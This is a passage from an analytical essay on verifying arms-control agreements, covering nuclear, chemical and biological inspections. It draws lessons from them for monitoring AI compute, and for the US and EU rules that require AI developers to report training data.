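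Russia led a campaign against this between about 2012 and 2014, and Argentina, Brazil, Iran and others shared some of its concerns. Their central argument was that states had consented to agreements with defined purposes and lists of information. If anything from any source could count, the lists no longer limited much, and the IAEA could treat two countries with similar reactors very differently on the basis of judgements that neither could check. Russia particularly disliked the use of foreign intelligence. It had a good example in the documents on a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which the United States had given to the IAEA and which the agency exposed as forgeries in March 2003.

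The IAEA (2014) responded with a long clarification for its board. It said that the concept created no new rights or duties and applied to every state with a safeguards agreement. Any differences in treatment would be based on objective factors, such as the type of agreement, the state's fuel cycle and its record of cooperation. Staff would assess the credibility of outside information before relying on it. The IAEA's main legal argument rests on INFCIRC/153, which gives the agency both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. Inspectors can't do that if they consider only what the state declares.

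The IAEA has the better legal argument. INFCIRC/153 restricts what the agency may demand and where its inspectors may go, but it doesn't require analysts to ignore satellite photographs. It also lists the character of a state's fuel cycle among the criteria for planning inspections. Russia's concern about evidence is harder to answer, because a state can't rebut intelligence it hasn't seen. The IAEA's assurances calmed the dispute, but many governments remained wary of giving analysts so much discretion.

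### Centrifuge parts and uranium ore in the Iran deal

In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran agreed to the widest monitoring any state has accepted in peacetime. The *JCPOA* (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) describes its measures as voluntary. For ten years it limited Iran to about 5,060 working centrifuges of its basic type, and for fifteen years to 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The Obama administration estimated that these limits would extend breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

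That estimate depended on an accurate count of Iran's centrifuges. For 20 years, Iran would therefore let inspectors count and number every rotor tube and bellows, two parts that most of its centrifuges needed, and continuously monitor the machines that made them. For 25 years, inspectors would monitor all uranium ore concentrate, from the mill or port to the plant that converts it for enrichment. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

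To cheat with a hidden enrichment hall, Iran would also have needed a hidden rotor workshop and a hidden source of uranium ore, and each extra site would have given foreign intelligence another chance to detect the cheating. This is the best argument for monitoring lawful activity upstream of a limit. Such monitoring works well for rotors because they are physical objects that few factories can make. It would work for advanced AI chips for the same reason, but not for research code, which anyone who has it can copy.

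Critics focused on the procedure for inspecting suspected sites elsewhere, including military ones. Iran had 14 days to satisfy inspectors. If it didn't, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran could therefore delay access for 24 days. Supporters answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove in that time. This is a fair reply for enrichment, but a team working on explosives or computer simulations could clear out a room in an afternoon.

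### Section T and weapon design

Some of that work was banned outright. Section T of the deal's first annex named four activities that could contribute to designing a bomb:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- systems that detonate explosives at several points simultaneously
- high-speed and X-ray cameras suited to studying such explosions
- neutron sources driven by explosives

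Iran could use the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes if the commission approved and monitors watched. The ban had no expiry date.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a long investigation into Iran's possible weapons research, which the IAEA closed with a final assessment in December 2015. The agency judged that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although it called the later calculations incomplete and fragmented. Much of its evidence on weapons research came from documents that other governments had supplied, and inspectors would not have found that evidence by monitoring centrifuges.

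The deal was less specific about how anyone would verify Section T. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that the agency's tools were limited because Iran had not committed in Section T to make declarations or provide access. Russia argued that the section was outside the IAEA's responsibilities. The Trump administration replied that a ban without inspections was an empty promise. It could point to the deal's procedure for suspected sites, which covered concerns about any of Iran's commitments. From late 2017 the IAEA listed Section T in its reports among the commitments it was verifying, but did not explain how it was doing so.

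Carmon and Savyon (2019), in *How Iran Deceived US Intelligence Community*, went further, writing that the deal allowed Iran to develop a nuclear explosive device under certain conditions. They work for MEMRI, a Washington research group strongly critical of Iran's government. The deal's text doesn't support this, because the exception covers only detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes. But the lack of declarations was a weakness. If Iran had been required to list its high-speed cameras, inspectors could have visited them, and an unlisted camera would have been evidence of a breach.

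A list wouldn't have helped with computer models. A bomb simulation can run on ordinary computers and leaves no physical trace to sample. To find one, inspectors would have to search the files of Iranian physicists, who also do conventional military work, and only people who understood weapon design could recognise it. The world would learn of a breach from a defector or a stolen archive. The ban still had some value, because a single leaked file would prove a violation and end any argument about civilian uses.

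### Interviews with weapons scientists

Scientists know things that the files leave out, but neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Additional Protocol lists interviews among the things inspectors may do. Both mention records, measurements, samples and seals. Inspectors talk to staff all the time, but a state that refuses to produce a particular person may not be breaking any specific rule.

In Iraq, the Security Council supplied the missing authority through Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country, and to take the person's family abroad too. By 7 March 2003, the UN inspectors responsible for chemical, biological and missile work had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the preceding week. Hans Blix, who led those inspectors, told the Council that undue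 influence was difficult to rule out in interviews held inside Iraq. He planned to ask for interviews abroad, but the invasion began two weeks later.

The interviews, along with documents and site visits, helped the IAEA to conclude, correctly, that Iraq had bought its high-strength aluminium tubes for rockets and not for centrifuges. But they did not uncover the blueprints and key parts that Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, had buried in his garden after the 1991 war. He revealed them to the Americans only after Saddam fell, and said that he had kept quiet because he feared for his family. Hussein Kamel, who had talked freely in Jordan in 1995, died within days of returning to Iraq the next year.

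In Iran the IAEA lacked the power that Resolution 1441 had given it in Iraq to interview anyone it chose. For years it asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist it came to regard as the head of the weapons effort, and Iran always refused. Some of the best testimony came from people outside the country. A member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran told the agency in 2007 that Iran had received information on bomb design, and a foreign explosives expert confirmed that he had worked in Iran.

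The Security Council named Fakhrizadeh in a sanctions list in 2007, and the entry mentioned the IAEA's request to interview him. At least four other Iranian nuclear scientists died in attacks between 2010 and 2012. In January 2012 an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council, without offering proof, that the killers might have used UN sanctions lists and IAEA interviews to find their targets. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, in an attack widely attributed to Israel. Israel's ambassador to France said that Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025. After these killings, no government in Iran's position will easily hand over a staff list. Proposals to interview AI researchers would raise the same fear, even if most researchers are more likely to be recruited by a rival than attacked.

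### Iran since 2021

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a stricter reporting rule that requires a state to describe a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors kept counting declared uranium under the ordinary safeguards agreement, but they lost the broadest monitoring, which had depended on a political bargain.

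On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement on new inspection procedures, signed in Cairo that September, lasted until November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

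The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that inspectors had recently visited only one of Iran's declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They could not account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They did not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant. Because they had not seen the centrifuge workshops since 2021, they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

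The missing uranium and the missing rotors are a bigger problem together than separately. At one unit of work a year each, 300 basic centrifuges could enrich 44 kg of the missing uranium to weapons grade in about three months. Either gap would matter less if inspectors could close the other, by finding the uranium or by confirming that every rotor was in a declared hall.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.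 In a November report, the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" for the return of its inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he also said that the IAEA probably wanted to inspect the sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that this was the agency's motive. But an inspector who recorded which tunnels and centrifuge halls had survived would produce information that could help an attacker plan the next strike. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass what it learns to other states, but it allows specific information to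 go to the Board of Governors when the board needs it, and the United States has a seat on the board.

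## Inspecting civilian industry: the chemical weapons treaty and the failed biological protocol

Nuclear plants are few, and governments already supervise them closely. Chemical plants are far more numerous, and most belong to private companies with trade secrets. Many could make a weapon, since some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents. In the 1990s governments negotiated a working inspection system for the chemical industry. They then tried to do the same for biotechnology, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

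### Three schedules and a fourth class

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in an amount that fits that purpose. This makes the ban very wide, but inspectors can't use it to decide where to go. The treaty therefore sets the scope of monitoring with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which don't narrow the ban.

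The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, sets out the criteria for the treaty's three schedules of chemicals in a background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals can help to make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and is one chemical step from mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

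A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the lists. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare every site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already handles these elements would need less conversion to make such weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

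For State A and State B, this class would belong in the outer ring of monitoring. Inspectors visit the plants because of what their equipment could make, not because anything about them is suspicious.

The rules are looser for more ordinary chemicals. The table draws on the treaty's annexes, including the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, and on UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from the British government office that handles inspections.

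| Class | State must declare | Inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
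| Other facilities | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

*Amounts are per year. For Schedule 2 they cover processing and consumption as well as production.*

The declarations vary in the same way. For a Schedule 2 plant, a state reports the building, its production capacity, the chemical's formula, the amounts made, the kinds of customer and the plans for the coming year. For a plant in the fourth class, it reports the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of production units and a rough range of output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It doesn't have to name the chemicals. The OPCW passes the lists of sites to other members on request, so the limited detail protects companies from foreign competitors.

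The lists can also be out of date. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was then on no schedule. The treaty still banned it because it was meant to poison someone, but no laboratory had to declare making it. Changes that put Novichoks on Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

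### How likely is a visit?

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It planned 241 a year before the Covid-19 pandemic and 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at sites in the fourth class. It picks fourth-class sites at random, weighted by their location and what it knows about them.

The treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept. A site in Schedule 2 or the fourth class does not have to accept more than two routine visits a year. For Schedule 3 and the fourth class together, a country's yearly maximum is three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in those groups, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can get at most eight visits, and one with 340 or more can get at most 20. Figures from India's National Authority (2024) show that India received 20 visits in these two groups in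 2014, which was the limit.

In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors would visit the average site once in fifty years. If the country used one site to make nerve agent for five years, the chance of a random visit in that time would be about 10 percent. Even then, the plant would have five days to clean up. The visits are too rare to catch much by themselves, but they make it risky to use an ordinary declared plant. A government that builds a secret plant instead has more to hide from foreign intelligence.

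### Managed access during an inspection

Suppose the OPCW selects a British site that makes an unlisted fluorine compound. It notifies the British government, which telephones the company at once. Two to four inspectors usually come. At the airport, British officials check the inspectors' passports, equipment and mandate, which is the document setting out what they are to verify. The officials stay with the inspectors throughout the visit, to help the company and to keep the inspectors within the mandate.

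At the plant, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors need it because the declaration doesn't describe how the plant makes its products. They then propose a list of places to see and discuss it with the company and the officials. Typical requests include production units, control rooms, warehouses, waste treatment and the first-aid room, where a stock of nerve-agent antidotes would be suspicious.

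Managed access lets a company protect its secrets during an inspection. Staff can put away unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. If the secret is the temperature that makes a process cheap, staff can cover the temperature display and still show the pipes, tanks and waste. The inspectors' main task at such a plant is to confirm the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, which they can do without knowing the temperature. Another method is "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a building, a filing cabinet or a set of documents, and the company may black out unrelated secrets there. Because the inspectors choose, the company can't steer them to a room it has cleaned.

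Inspectors check the records last. For a listed chemical, they calculate a mass balance from purchases, production, sales and waste, much as nuclear inspectors do. For an unlisted chemical, they check only total output, and they see records only if both sides agree that this would help.

Inspectors sometimes also test for listed chemicals. Plant staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and a sample leaves the country only if the government agrees. The OPCW can set its instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so inspectors learn whether sarin is present but not what the company makes. An article in War on the Rocks proposes applying the same principle to data on AI computing.

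The inspectors write a draft report within 24 hours of finishing. The company can correct errors, ask the inspectors to remove sensitive details and agree with them how secret the report should be. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that their hard drives are blank and that they are taking no papers without the company's consent. The OPCW's staff may see commercial secrets only if their work requires it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as its main articles, and in Britain unauthorised disclosure is a crime.

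If a company hides so much that inspectors can't rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, the inspectors record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member that the country is breaking the treaty. In Britain the company could also face prosecution. UKNA advises firms to use managed access sparingly, since routine use would arouse suspicion and bring more questions.

### Why no one has requested a challenge inspection

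Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice and can't refuse, although a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

The host country can still delay an inspection. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, it has 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the site's perimeter. It can then spend another 72 hours disputing where the perimeter should run. The total of four and a half days is far less than the 24 days in the Iran deal, but it is enough to empty a small laboratory. To make that harder, the convention requires the host to start recording every vehicle leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive.

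No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of cheating. An accuser must explain its suspicion and provide the information behind it, which may reveal its intelligence sources. American officials faced the same difficulty over Soviet telemetry. The accused member would benefit if inspectors found nothing, and it could also respond with a request of its own. Some officials worry that challenge inspections will stop deterring cheating if nobody requests them, and AI proposals that rely on such inspections could face the same problem.

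Syria was the hardest test of the treaty. It joined in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that all its declared weapons were gone. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. As in Iraq before 1991, checking what the government had declared was easier than finding what it had left out. The OPCW also documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined and traced some of them to the Syrian armed forces. Syria began cooperating in the search for undeclared weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government took over.

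### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. From 1995 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to add checks. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes (research on protection against germ weapons), their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and some work with dangerous germs. International staff would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

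On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that the United States would not accept the draft and that no amendments could repair it. He had three main objections.

The first was that the protocol would catch almost nobody. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. A country can grow a large batch from a single vial in days, so it would need no large stockpile, and it could sterilise the equipment before a visit. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a plant is making weapons, and that a visit would expose a weapons plant one time in twenty. A visit that finds nothing then lowers the chance only to 9.5 percent.

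Mahley's second objection was that inspections could expose trade secrets. At a chemical plant, inspectors can test for sarin without learning the company's recipe, but in biotechnology the organism itself may be the most valuable secret, and a few stolen cells can be enough to grow it. The American drug companies' trade association opposed random visits.

The third objection was that declarations and visits would expose American biodefence work. An enemy who knew which germs the United States was preparing for could choose others.

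Supporters, including many of America's European allies, replied that the protocol was meant to deter violations and that no one expected it to prove compliance. A false declaration would itself be evidence, and a government hiding a weapons programme would have to keep up its cover story in front of specialists. The draft let the host decide how much visitors saw, and British trial inspections had suggested that companies could protect their secrets. A secret biodefence programme can look like a weapons programme to other countries, so declaring it would reassure them.

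That September, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out how easily a hostile state or terrorists could do so. The plant made only harmless germs, but its success supported Mahley's first objection. However, as the protocol's supporters said, a foreign government that discovered such a plant by itself would probably have assumed it was making weapons.

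The objection about detection was the strongest, and the supporters' reply about trade secrets strengthened it, because inspectors can establish little from a visit if the host can hide a lot. American negotiators were partly responsible for that weakness, since they had spent years pressing for less intrusive visits. Their government then rejected the draft partly because the visits were too weak.

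The dispute also had political causes. War on the Rocks mentions a quarrel over export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), some officials under President George W. Bush believed certain multilateral agreements restrained the United States without limiting its potential adversaries.

The negotiations never recovered, and in 2026 the convention still has no standing system of inspection. In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda, but its session in December 2024 ended without agreement. The group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

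### When no bargain exists

The two sides in Geneva disagreed about how much inspectors could see before inspections themselves became a danger. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem mathematically. State A monitors State B, which might arm in secret. The level of monitoring, τ, is the chance in each period that A detects B's secret arming if it is happening. B can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race.

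An agreement then has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Transparency.** τ must be at least τ_min, the lowest level at which cheating doesn't pay for B.
- **Security.** τ must be no higher than τ_max, the highest level at which A would still prefer to keep the agreement rather than exploit what it has learned.

If τ_min is greater than τ_max, no bargain exists. Any inspections thorough enough for A are too dangerous for B.

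The first threshold follows from B's incentives. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, k its cost, and G what B gains from being armed compared with being caught. Let S be the most that A can offer B for complying, which B loses if A finds out. A finds out if the work succeeds, because the new weapon becomes obvious, and otherwise with probability τ. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, B will comply when

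[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

If S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, B expects to gain 5 by cheating and to lose 2 + 8τ, so τ_min is about 0.38. If B learns to arm faster and λ rises to 0.3, the expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 3 + 7τ, so τ_min rises to about 0.71. If B's secrets put τ_max at 0.6, an agreement is possible in the first case with any level of monitoring between 0.38 and 0.6. In the second case, no agreement is possible unless managed access protects enough secrets to raise τ_max above 0.71. An agreement is therefore easier to reach when breakout time is longer, which lowers τ_min, or when managed access protects more secrets, which raises τ_max.

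In the model, if inspections revealed nothing that A could exploit, a bargain would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could allow enough inspection to make A nearly certain of catching any violation.

The test-ban talks of 1963, which War on the Rocks describes, show the gap in practice. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government worried about spying, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgements, and the two sides disagreed about other things too, but they never found a number that both would accept. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests out.

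Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The case is persuasive because Iraq had no weapons programme to hide. In general, though, no one can measure the two thresholds directly, so when talks fail it is easy to say afterwards that the thresholds must have crossed.

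The chemical treaty fits the model fairly well. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so τ_min is modest. τ_max is fairly high because most secrets in a chemical plant are commercial and the inspectors work for an international organisation. For biological weapons, τ_min is higher because a small hidden laboratory can be enough, and τ_max is lower because some of the relevant sites do secret defence work.

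### Telling weapons from industry

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace these differences to two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's size and appearance, how developers build it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone can convert a civilian version to military use. Monitors need to see more when these uses are hard to tell apart. The second feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is highly integrated, monitors also learn more about activities the agreement doesn't cover.

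| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: states use their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: states accept close inspection | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

*How Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies, with the result for arms control.*

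Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed because the United States wanted to inspect both. Within a decade missiles were kept in underground silos, unlike space rockets, so the United States could do without inspections. For satellites, telling the uses apart became harder. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also damage one.

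The line between chemistry and biology is less clear than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe write that chemical and biological weapons both have narrow military uses and related civilian technologies throughout the economy, but they classify chemical technology as narrow and modern biotechnology as wide. The difference in how much material each weapon requires isn't one of their two measures, but it probably explains at least as much as they do about why the chemical industry has inspectors and the biotechnology industry doesn't.

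### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of a system's military purpose would be deep in its code, and armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which is too late for an agreement meant to keep a dangerous system from existing.

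Computing looks more promising to monitor than AI as a whole, and War on the Rocks places it between missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster uses thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain and draws a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

A cap on computation also makes the difficulty of telling military from civilian training less of a problem, because it applies to both. Monitors have to tell a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP from a smaller one, or from a cluster that is only answering customers' questions, but they don't have to find out what the model is for. This is closer to checking a chemical plant's tonnage than to judging the purpose of a fermenter.

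*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the chemical treaty as a model and favours FLOP thresholds partly because of that resemblance. It proposes that a panel of experts revise the limits regularly. Because algorithms keep improving, the panel would have to act faster than the chemical treaty's members did on Novichoks.

Integration is a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI computing than to inspecting chemistry. A data centre may well hold a government's intelligence files, which a chemical plant seldom does, and even a record of how busy its chips are could show when the armed forces are using them. The OPCW's methods would still help inspectors count chips or check totals. But research code is more like a production strain in biotechnology, and inspectors who wanted to read it would face the objections Mahley raised in Geneva.

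## Laws that collect data on AI capability without capping it

Governments can get capability data from companies on their own territory more easily than from each other. American officials and the European Union have both drawn up rules that require AI developers to report on training that is legal. Neither set of rules limits how capable a model may be.

### The American rule of 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information on the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed regular reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, a company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it met either of two thresholds, or planned to within six months:

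- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second.

A cluster at the second threshold has about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, it would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The bureau would therefore have learned of any cluster that could finish a reportable run in a month or less, even if its owner planned no such run. A cluster half that size could do the same run in two months, and its owner would have had to report only the run.

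After a company notified the bureau, the bureau would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover current and planned training, security against intruders, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters after training), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Biden's officials particularly wanted to know whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The draft let the bureau add other topics. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters, so that officials would know why it had stopped sending notifications.

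The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours of work a year. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau therefore had to connect its questions to defence. It argued that arms manufacturers would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models, how reliable they were and how easily an enemy could steal them. The act also barred officials from publishing the answers unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defence.

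Critics thought this connection was too weak. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history. An article in Lawfare said the part of the act he relied on was a collection of administrative provisions with a marginal role. The act does mention industrial studies, so a count of clusters and large training runs seems to fall within it. A standing demand for safety-test results is harder to describe as an industrial study. Russia had made a similar complaint about the IAEA.

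In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 shows the problem, since an American company could have matched it with one twenty-fifth of the computation that triggered a report. The bureau planned to update the thresholds, but to do so it would also have needed data from companies below them.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the instruction the bureau had been following. The underlying powers were also temporary, since Congress had most recently extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026, according to another Lawfare article.

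### Who sees what under the EU's AI Act

The European Union set its requirements in the AI Act, a statute that no single official can revoke. *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep records of how they trained and tested each model and how it performed. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Providers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model that poses systemic risk.

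The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most leading providers have signed, includes a form for this information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* gives some readers more precise information than others.

| Item | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
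| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Kinds of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
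| Reasons for design choices | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |

*Selected items from the form. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.*

The public sees only a summary of the content used for training. The AI Office gets the rest only on request, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to ask through the AI Office.

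Officials can check some of these figures against one another. Suppose a company reports a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. At 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, the run should have taken about 700,000 chip-days. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run should have used about 23,000 megawatt-hours. If the company reported only 8,000, officials would have reason to ask for an explanation. But a company that understated its computation could understate the other figures to match, and officials would then need outside evidence, such as a grid operator's records.

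The descriptions of training reveal much less than State A wanted from B's research code. In 400 words, a company can name its main methods and say that it trained a model first on web text and then on human ratings, but a competitor couldn't copy the model from that. If the Commission needs more, it can demand any additional information necessary to assess compliance under *Article 91*. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code.

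The confidentiality rules are in *Article 78*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Officials must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The Commission can change the list of required documentation as technology develops, much as the IAEA's board can update its list of centrifuge parts.

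### What the EU has enforced so far

The documentation duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed the act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

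The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These summaries are the least sensitive item on the list, and the companies had had a year to write them.

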